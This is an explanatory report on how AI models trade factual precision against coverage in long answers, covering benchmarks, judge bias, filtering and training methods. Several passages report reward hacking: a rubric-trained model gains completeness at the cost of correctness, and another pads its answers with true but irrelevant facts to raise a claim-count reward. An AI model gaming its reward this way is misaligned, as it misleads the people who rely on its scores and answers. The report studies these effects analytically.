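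The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact that the error had changed. GAMUT's checks are mostly this specific, so it should catch errors about the listed points more often than the medical rubrics did, but it has no such advantage with unexpected additions. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against web searches, on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. This flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, some of which may have contained real mistakes. Adding a similar check to GAMUT would address its main weakness, errors in unexpected additions, but the results would need careful interpretation.

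This blind spot matters more if developers train models on a rubric score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model this way on medical questions, using rubrics that gave about 90% of their weight to including things. Three stronger models compared answers from before and after training. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of the questions, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 and factual correctness fell by 0.85. GAMUT's penalty would partly discourage errors on listed points, but it would not discourage errors elsewhere in an answer.

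### Gemini as author, judge and winner

Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted GAMUT's questions and rubrics, judged the answers in the main results, and ranked first. Drafting and judging could each have helped it.

Judge models often favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even with yes-or-no criteria, and on HealthBench it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Judges can also favour related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking eight medical answers placed those from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did.

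Meta tested for this by having Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B grade all the answers again. Opus 4.8 ranked the 14 models in the same order as Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave Gemini the same score Gemini had given itself, 58.7. It gave its own answers 52.8, slightly less than the 53.1 Gemini had given them. This is strong evidence that Gemini didn't win by grading its own answers generously.

The results from the third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, are less reassuring. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* states that no judge favours its own answers, but Qwen gave itself a score 11.0 points higher than Gemini had given it, the largest increase for any model. The average increase for the twelve models outside the Qwen family was 6.5 points. Qwen might prefer its own answers or just overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. It also ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Opus 4.8, by 60.9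 to 60.1, so using this judge has the same effect on the order of that pair as reducing the penalty.

Agreement among the three judges can't rule out that Gemini gained an advantage from drafting rubrics, since all three used the same ones. If Gemini tends to mention certain facts about jollof rice, a rubric it drafted is more likely to include them, and any fair judge would then give Gemini credit for them.

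Two annotators reviewed each question, with a third to settle disagreements. A small in-house team revised Gemini's draft rubrics in two rounds, and could remove wrong points and add missing ones. But the team started from Gemini's list, and between the two rounds Gemini refined its own drafts under instructions to keep the valid points and add to them. Meta used an in-house team because a general pool of annotators "could not improve on the LLM-generated rubrics". This suggests that the drafts were good, but also that much of Gemini's selection survived.

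The size of any advantage is hard to estimate. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of judging it. Three models wrote texts for translation, and an independent program scored the translations. When the texts were in languages with little training data, such as Bemba, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own test than on the others' tests. For English texts, the effect was close to zero. GAMUT's questions are in English, so this is weak evidence that Gemini's wording of them doesn't favour Gemini. But a translation test has no list of required facts, so the result is of little use for judging GAMUT's rubrics. *Silencer* (2025) found that models that write both the questions and the answer labels can also favour themselves, and concluded that the bias has several causes.

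Some evidence suggests that Gemini's lead is partly real. Gemini models also had the highest coverage on FACTS Multimodal, where people wrote the rubrics, although that benchmark comes from Google. One test would be to have Claude or GPT draft new rubrics for a few hundred of the GAMUT questions and see whether the ranking changes.

### Removing the images

Meta also released a version without images, in which each question names its subject. It drops the check for identifying the subject, which would now be trivial, and keeps the other checks. These are the scores on the 1,806 questions that work without a picture:

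| Model | Text only | With image | Gain without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7 | 58.7 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 57.9 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2 | 51.8 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 50.5 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.9 | 53.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5 | 42.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 34.2 | 22.3 |

Models score 6.8 to 22.3 points higher when they don't have to identify the subject, and the gains vary enough to change the ranking. Meta describes the effect as roughly constant across models, which is true for most of them. But Opus 4.8 gains the least of all 14 models and falls from third to fifth, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 10.5 points to 1.4. The main ranking would therefore mislead someone choosing a model for ordinary typed questions.

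The penalty may explain part of the change. A model that mistakes one car for another will probably also get the engine, performance figures and common faults wrong, and each error lowers the score far more than an omission would. If Opus 4.8 says less when it is unsure which car it is looking at, it avoids many of these penalties. When the question names the car, that caution helps much less, and the points it leaves out matter more. The text-only results include only total scores, so they can't show whether this happened.

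## Why fuller answers tend to contain more errors, and what changes the balance

A model that gives less detail when it can't identify a car gives up some completeness to avoid errors. Any long answer involves the same choice. A model writing a biography can start with the facts it is most confident about, but adding more means including facts it is less confident about, and some of those will be wrong.

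### When a claim is worth stating

Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one costs k points and silence earns 0. If a claim has probability p of being true, stating it earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is more than silence earns only if

p > k/(1 + k)

A claim is worth stating if it is more than 50% likely to be true when k = 1, or more than 90% likely when k = 9.

Imagine a model that could make ten claims about someone, with chances of being true of 99%, 98%, 96%, 93%, 91%, 85%, 75%, 65%, 45% and 30%. The penalty decides where it should stop:

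| Penalty k | Chance needed | Claims stated | Expected correct claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 10 | 7.8 | 78% |
| 1 | above 50% | 8 | 7.0 | 88% |
| 4 | above 80% | 6 | 5.6 | 94% |
| 9 | above 90% | 5 | 4.8 | 95% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. A higher penalty only makes its answer shorter and more precise, with fewer true facts.

The rule assigns no penalty for omitting a claim, which is wrong when the reader needs that claim. If the penalty for omitting it is m, the threshold drops to (k − m)/(1 + k). With k = 4 and m = 1, that is 60% instead of 80%. The rule also assumes that the model can estimate how likely each claim is to be true and how much an error would hurt the reader. A chatbot can usually estimate these only roughly.

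### Longer biographies, lower precision

In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues measured how precision changes with length by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Precision, checked against Wikipedia and then the web, was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects that were not people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

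These averages hide how accurate the added material is, because every long biography also contains the safe facts. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the claims added between 200 and 500 words were about 89% correct:

(5 × 90.5 − 2 × 92.2) / 3 = 89.4

The same calculation gives an accuracy of 89.9% for the second hundred words. So the first hundred words were unusually accurate, and the accuracy of new material hardly fell after that. This is only a rough estimate, because GPT-4o wrote a new biography for each length rather than extending the shorter one.

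By the threshold rule, the extra 300 words are worth having unless a false claim does more than about eight times as much harm as a true one does good. Someone preparing to interview the person would probably want them, but someone writing an obituary might not.

### Testing the rival explanations

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model runs short of reliable facts and starts including doubtful ones. They used the biographies to test it against two alternatives.

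Another possible explanation, that errors cause more errors, has little support in the researchers' tests. They marked each claim as right or wrong and measured how well each mark predicted later ones. After an error, the next claim was slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect disappeared beyond the next claim. They also planted errors in the opening sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from it. The precision of the continuation was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the model continued from its own opening.

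The other possible explanation is that a text becomes harder to continue accurately as it gets longer. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section's precision stayed between about 92% and 93% however long the first section was.

To test facts exhaustion, the researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two topics. They pooled the answers so that both versions devoted the same number of words to each topic. Splitting raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. This effectively compares the first 200 words on a topic with the first 400, so it is good evidence that the model gets less reliable as it goes deeper into one subject.

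One of the paper's own examples fits the theory less well. The 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to 2009. The paper presents this as a speculative addition, but the 100-word version had already dated the appointment to February 2010, so GPT-4o apparently got a fact wrong that it could get right.

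*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) gives more reason to doubt that running out of easy facts fully explains the errors in longer answers. It compares questions asked one at a time with the same questions bundled into a request for a longer answer. Almost all the models were more accurate on the single questions. In the longer answers, accuracy fell for facts requested later, and both correct and incorrect facts tended to come in runs. The user had chosen the facts, so the models couldn't start with the easy ones and run out. Requesting many specific facts at once therefore seems to lower accuracy in itself. The runs are weaker evidence that one error leads to another, because an obscure subject could also produce several wrong answers in a row.

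### Stronger models can do better on both

The trade-off is strongest within a single model. A better model can give an answer that is both fuller and more accurate. Suppose a stronger model halves the chance of error on each of the ten claims in the earlier example. With a penalty of 4, it should now state eight claims instead of six, and on average 7.5 of them would be correct instead of 5.6. Its precision would stay at 94%, or rise to 97% if it stated only the original six claims. A developer can therefore use the same improvement to make answers fuller, more accurate or some of each. This may be why GPT-4's biographies in the original FActScore study were about as precise as ChatGPT's but contained many more claims.

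Larger models often give answers that are both more accurate and more complete. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports results for two untuned Qwen2.5 models on LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers based on Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter model had a precision of 0.36 and a coverage of 0.53, while the 32-billion-parameter model had 0.45 and 0.66. The paper measures coverage against a target of 32 supported claims instead of a reference list.

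Models also differ in how accurate they remain when they add facts. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), several models edited doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When a reply was under 200 characters, the edited versions contained between 1.45 and 1.9 times as many facts as the original. For most of the models, precision was 12 to 23 points lower on these short replies than on long ones. Mistral's, for example, was 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash added fewer facts than the others, and its precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length.

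### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

When a model leaves a fact out or gets it wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by Google researchers, tries to separate these two causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig.

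To find out whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the passage from Wikipedia, cut off just before the answer. The model completes the sentence in one task and answers a question about it in the other, with eight attempts at each. The researchers count the fact as stored if the model gets more than half of its attempts right on at least one task.

To test whether the model can recall the fact, they remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, in different words, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. To pass, the model has to get more than half of its responses to each question right. It takes the test twice, once without "thinking" (answering immediately) and once after working through intermediate steps.

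For the strongest of the 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the results were:

- They had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.
- They could not recall 26% to 34% of the facts without thinking.
- They could not recall 11% to 12% even with thinking.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. But without thinking, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

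Smaller models do store fewer facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. As the Gemma models grew, storage improved much more than recall, so recall failures made up a growing share of their errors.

The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall. A model is counted as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as able to recall it only if it passes all four recall tests. The storage tests also provide about 100 words of helpful context. But the multiple-choice results suggest that the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the models could recognize answers they couldn't produce. Questions asked in reverse (which band, given the club) were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but no harder when the models could choose from a list.

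Calderon and colleagues tested only short answers about facts from Wikipedia. If the result carries over to long answers, many omissions are facts that the model could have included. Improving recall would then make many claims more likely to be true, and the model could say more without lowering the confidence required to include a claim.

### Willingness to answer

Models also differ in how sure they need to be before they answer. AA-Omniscience v1.1, the Artificial Analysis test of short factual questions, measures this with a net score that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This scoring is the threshold rule with k = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

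The benchmark's page lists different leaders for each measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (lower setting), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

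Newer models have since taken the top places for accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, because it usually guessed when it didn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon knew fewer of the answers but was much better at declining to answer when it didn't know. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

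Fable scores higher than Carbon unless the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about 0.5. With no penalty, Fable leads 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1, Carbon leads 54 to 46, and with a penalty of 4, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable about −20. But a model that knew the penalty might behave differently. On a similar test, Epoch AI almost stopped models from declining to answer by adding a few lines to the prompt.

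On AA-Omniscience, a model either answers or declines each question. A long answer involves dozens of similar choices about which details to include, and the model can leave out a doubtful detail without declining the question. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that a model's long answers will contain fewer errors.

### Asking for a shorter or safer answer

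The simplest way to change the balance is to ask for a different length. In the biographies, asking for 100 words instead of 500 raised precision by four points but removed most of the detail. Asking for a fuller answer works less reliably. When Santillana told models to state every fact that the Formula 1 data supported, average coverage fell.

Asking a model to say only what it is sure of may not work either. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, added an instruction to Mistral 7B's prompt to give only information it was 80%, 90% or 100% confident in. They then counted how many biographies reached that level of precision against Wikipedia:

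| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone did not help. The researchers trained the model on biographies it had written, after deleting the claims it was least confident in until each biography met a target. Even after this training, fewer than a quarter of the biographies reached their target.

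In the last row, the trained model did better when asked for 100% than when asked for 90%, which is odd because every completely correct biography is also at least 90% correct. It seems to have learned to be very careful when asked for 100%, but not to adjust its caution by degrees. Gong and colleagues say frontier models don't reliably follow such instructions either, but Mistral 7B is small and old, so these figures are a poor guide to how badly current models do.

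### Reasoning and search

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It helped far less often with facts that the models had not stored. It also reduced the disadvantage of rare facts. So for short answers, thinking probably makes a model both more accurate and more complete, though it uses more computation.

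Early results for long answers were much worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two reasoning models with similar models that did not reason first. These are averages over six sets of questions, with claims checked by web search:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
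| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ gave more true facts but also many more false ones, the usual trade-off. R1 gave fewer true facts and more false ones. The researchers suspect that developers had trained these models to reason about mathematics and code and had neglected factual accuracy. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so their results are weak evidence about reasoning in current models, but they do show that reasoning doesn't automatically make a long answer more accurate.

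Search can help with both accuracy and completeness, because it gives the model facts it would otherwise have to recall. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, gave models the relevant reference text along with each question. With that text, the answers more often contained enough correct information to answer the question, for every model size and question set. On biographies of little-known people, a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had the person's Wikipedia page.

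This is the best case for search because the researchers supplied the right page. A real search can miss the page or return a misleading one.

### Deleting doubtful claims with a guarantee

Another approach is to let a model write freely and then delete its least certain claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to set the cut-off so that a chosen share of answers, such as 80%, will contain no false claims. Their program has four steps:

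1. GPT-4 answers the question and splits its answer into claims.
2. It writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim gets a score for how many of them also contain it.
3. People check the claims in the answers to a set of practice questions. For each practice answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off at which every surviving claim is correct.
4. The program sorts these cut-offs and picks one high enough for the target.

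The program ranks the cut-offs for the n practice questions from lowest to highest and, for a target of 1 − α, picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 50 questions and a target of 80%, that is the 41st. The cut-off a new question needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions around the 50 known ones, so the 41st is high enough with probability 41/51, or just over 80%. The program then deletes every claim in the new answer that scores below the chosen cut-off.

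This works however bad the scores are, because the program deletes more when they are worse. But the new questions must be of the same kind as the practice ones. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the chance for an individual answer may be below 80%.

Before filtering, about 25% to 30% of GPT-4's biographies were completely correct. Filtering out about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 points. A filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy still covers his newspaper career, books and teaching, but omits his date of birth.

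The target is much stricter than it sounds, because one false claim makes the whole answer count as incorrect. If an answer has 20 claims and errors are independent, each claim needs about a 99% chance of being true for the whole answer to be correct 80% of the time. Under the threshold rule, that standard would make sense only if an error did nearly 100 times as much harm as a true claim did good. Filtering only removes claims, so it can't increase coverage.

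Later researchers have tried to make the filter less wasteful. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with chains of reasoning, where a step may not make sense if the one before it is deleted, and keeps only claims that are correct and fit together coherently. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cut-off to the question, so that answers to easy questions lose fewer claims than answers to hard ones.

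Two other papers apply the filter to answers based on search. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the model searches in several stages, and in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), it chooses what to look up. In both, stricter targets still generally produce more fully supported answers, but answers keep fewer claims and some are empty.

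An empty answer contains no errors, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that many filtered answers were empty or nearly empty at strict targets. They also found that the guarantee fails easily. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from Qwen3 4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. A company that switches to a new model would therefore need people to check a new set of practice answers.

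When the researchers replaced some of the true claims in the answers with convincing false ones, the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the practice answers brought that share back up to the target, but many more answers then came back empty. The scores couldn't separate the false claims from the true ones, so the filter removed both.

### Training for accuracy and detail together

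Developers can also change the balance by rewarding a model during training for answers that are both accurate and detailed. Huang and Chen (2024) did this early on with small open models in *FACTALIGN*. Their method counts a whole answer as a good example if its F1@100 is above 0.75, which requires many supported claims, and a sentence as good only if every claim in it is supported. They report that the trained models gave more information without losing precision.

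*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which researchers at Baidu released in September 2025, describes a method called dual-fact alignment. The untrained model answers each question eight times, a program checks the claims against Wikipedia, and the supported claims become a checklist. During training, the model receives one reward for covering the checklist and another for not contradicting it. A third reward comes from a separate model that estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

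The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters several times, giving the rewards different weights. These are its results on LongWiki:

| Weights: coverage, no contradictions, truth | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.490 | 0.695 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.552 | 0.681 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.679 | 0.434 |
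| 0, 0, 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 |

With the weights in the fourth row, which the researchers chose for their main model, training raised precision by 12 points and coverage by 2. On LongFact, the same model gained 2 points of precision and 16 of coverage. When nothing rewarded coverage, as in the last two rows, precision rose a lot, but the model left out much more than it did before training. This is the clearest published example of the trade-off within one model, and of how training can improve both precision and coverage.

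Every item on the checklist came from answers the model gave before the training, so the training was not designed to teach it new facts. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they don't reliably produce.

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, published in August 2025, is easier to write down. If an answer has T claims and F of them pass a web check, the reward is

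F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The first part is close to ordinary precision, the second rewards detail, and W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 if it doesn't. The settings λ and μ control how much detail and the judge's preference count. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several settings and averaged the results over their six sets of questions:

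| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
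| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model raised precision by 23 points and gave 23% more supported claims. λ was 0 for this model, so the gain in detail came without any direct reward for it, although the abstract attributes the results to a reward that includes detail. The +1 in the first part of the reward may have helped a little. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.50, and one with nine claims, all correct, scores 0.90, so a one-sentence answer is no longer the safest choice.

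The table also shows why counting true claims is not enough. The "precision and detail" model has the highest precision and far more supported claims than the main model, but the judge preferred its answers only 37% of the time. It had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave a disclaimer that it had few details about his work, followed by a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

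Both projects used small models and measured the gains with automatic checkers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that no humans checked their results, and that a model can learn the quirks of the checker used to reward it. They used a faster version of the checker in training and the standard version for the final scores, which reduces this risk only slightly. The improvements in precision are large enough that some of them are probably real. The coverage figures are harder to interpret because neither project compared the final answers with an independent list of what a reader needed to know.

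## How frontier models compare on precision and coverage

Prompts, search tools and length limits can change a model's precision and coverage, just as training can. Two models' figures are therefore comparable only if the researchers kept everything except the model the same.

### Rules for a fair comparison

A precision-coverage profile is a model's precision and coverage side by side, for a stated task, prompt and length. Profiles are easiest to compare on a plot with coverage on one axis and precision on the other. A model can be ruled out if another model is better on both measures. On FACTS Multimodal, for example, this rules out eleven of the fifteen models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. That leaves GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, whose answers have fewer contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, whose answers cover more. The choice among the remaining models depends on how harmful errors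 and omissions are.

Small gaps between models may be luck, so researchers should give every model the same questions and compare their scores question by question. Suppose one model covers 90% of the points on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, while another covers 80% and 30%. Each model's scores vary so much that their separate error bars might overlap, but the first model is ten points ahead on every question. Researchers can use a paired bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the average difference. They draw many random sets of questions from the test, allowing repeats, and calculate the average difference for each set.

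The prompt and tools also have to match. BRIE, the Stanford test on hospital records, shows why, because Cahoon and colleagues ran every model in several ways. This table gives precision against the reference answer, then coverage, for two of them:

| Model | Most recent notes | 50 passages closest in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.41 / 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.73 |
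| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.62 |

When both models are given the recent notes, GPT-5.4 scores higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on precision and coverage. But Haiku given the selected passages covers more than GPT-5.4 given the recent notes, so a comparison that mixed the two methods could mislead a hospital about which model leaves out less.

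Testing each model with several methods also shows which differences persist across them. Opus 4.7's precision stayed between 0.35 and 0.43, and GPT-5.4's between 0.49 and 0.58. Opus 4.7 therefore adds more to its answers than GPT-5.4 does, regardless of how it gets the records.

Length is harder to control for, because a shorter answer isn't always less complete. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the experts' reference answers average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, at about 2,320 words. GPT-5.5 wrote about 990 words and still had the second-highest share of answers that met every criterion. Much of the extra length in other models' answers came from section headings and from background the question didn't require. Researchers should therefore report length alongside precision and coverage.

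### FactRBench: twelve models in 2025

Liu, Zhang and colleagues published an early comparison of both precision and coverage in *VERIFACT* (May 2025). They tested twelve models on FactRBench, a set of 1,096 real questions. Of these, 649 are requests that people had sent to chatbots, and 447 come from Reddit forums that expect evidence-based answers, such as AskHistorians.

VeriFact, a program for measuring precision, adds a repair step between splitting an answer into claims and checking them against web pages. An older program turned a sentence about gold into the claim that its price could drop by 20% to 50% or more, leaving out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. VeriFact uses three models to find claims that are missing information like this, then rewrites them. When people repaired such claims by hand, a quarter of them got a different verdict. Fewer counted as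 supported and more as contradicted, so badly split claims had made the models look more accurate than they were.

The list for measuring coverage came from two places. For the Reddit questions, it contains the facts in popular answers written by people. The chatbot requests had no human answers, so the researchers pooled the supported claims from four models' answers. These are some of the results, in percent. An asterisk marks a model that helped write the list:

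| Model | Precision | Coverage | Coverage, chatbot requests | Coverage, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 52.4 | 77.1* | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.0 | 49.0 | 70.7* | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1 | 47.6 | 69.4* | 15.9 |
| Mistral 123B | 82.2 | 46.6 | 67.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5 | 46.1 | 68.4* | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.8 | 44.1 | 62.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 80.3 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 17.5 |

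GPT-4o came first overall on both precision and coverage. But Liu and colleagues stress that the most precise models don't necessarily have the highest coverage. Among the open-weight models, Qwen2.5 32B was the most precise and Mistral 123B had the highest coverage. Within each set of questions, too, the most precise model was not the one with the highest coverage.

GPT-4o's lead in coverage is doubtful, though. It scored 10 points higher than Mistral 123B on the chatbot requests, but some of the facts used to measure coverage there came from GPT-4o's own answers. On the Reddit questions, where the facts came from people's answers, the two models were level. The Reddit scores are all low and close together because several people's answers contain far more facts than one model is likely to mention, so these scores don't establish a different winner either.

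The models tested are all long out of date, but larger ones generally had higher precision and coverage than smaller ones from the same family. Between Mistral's smallest and largest models, precision rose from 75% to 82% and coverage from 36% to 47%.

### Peer review: what the scientists measured

A newer comparison, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), shows much larger differences between developers. It studied how well AI models review scientific papers, using 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose original peer reviews are public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. The models could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Each could make up to five criticisms per paper, with evidence for each.

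Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged, in order, whether each criticism was correct, significant, and supported by enough evidence. A criticism passed only if it met all three criteria, with the highest of three ratings for significance.

A criticism can fail because it is false or because it is irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction and gives an equation for it. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle-physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. That was true, but the expert called the comment irrelevant because CERN normally keeps such material internal.

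| Reviewer | Correct | Passes all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. Kim and colleagues describe the five-item limit as a stricter standard for the models. The limit may also have helped the models, since they could pick their strongest points, while human reviewers often list minor ones too.

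The three models reviewed the same papers, so the researchers could compare them paper by paper. GPT-5.2's pass rate was 8.0 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5's (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.3). Opus 4.5's was 2.2 points higher than Gemini 3.0 Pro's, but the interval for that difference includes zero (−2.8 to 7.3), so the study doesn't show which of the two is better.

### Peer review: twelve models on both measures

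Kim and colleagues then built an automatic test, PeerReview Bench, from 78 of the papers and ran twelve models on it with the same five-item limit. They defined the two measures as follows:

- Precision is the share of a model's criticisms that an AI judge rates as correct, significant and sufficiently supported by evidence.
- Coverage is the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the model also makes. These are the ones that passed all three tests with the scientists. The model has to make the same criticism of the same part of the paper, and GPT-5.4 decides whether two criticisms match.

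Precision here differs from the share of claims that are true, because a true but trivial criticism fails. It also differs from the share that match a reference answer, because a good criticism can pass even if no human reviewer thought of it.

The published F1 scores equal the harmonic mean of each model's average precision and coverage, so F0.5, which favours precision, can be calculated from the same averages:

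| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 | F0.5 | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 35.5 | 48.5 | 62.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 | 65.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.7 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 50.9 | 4.6 |
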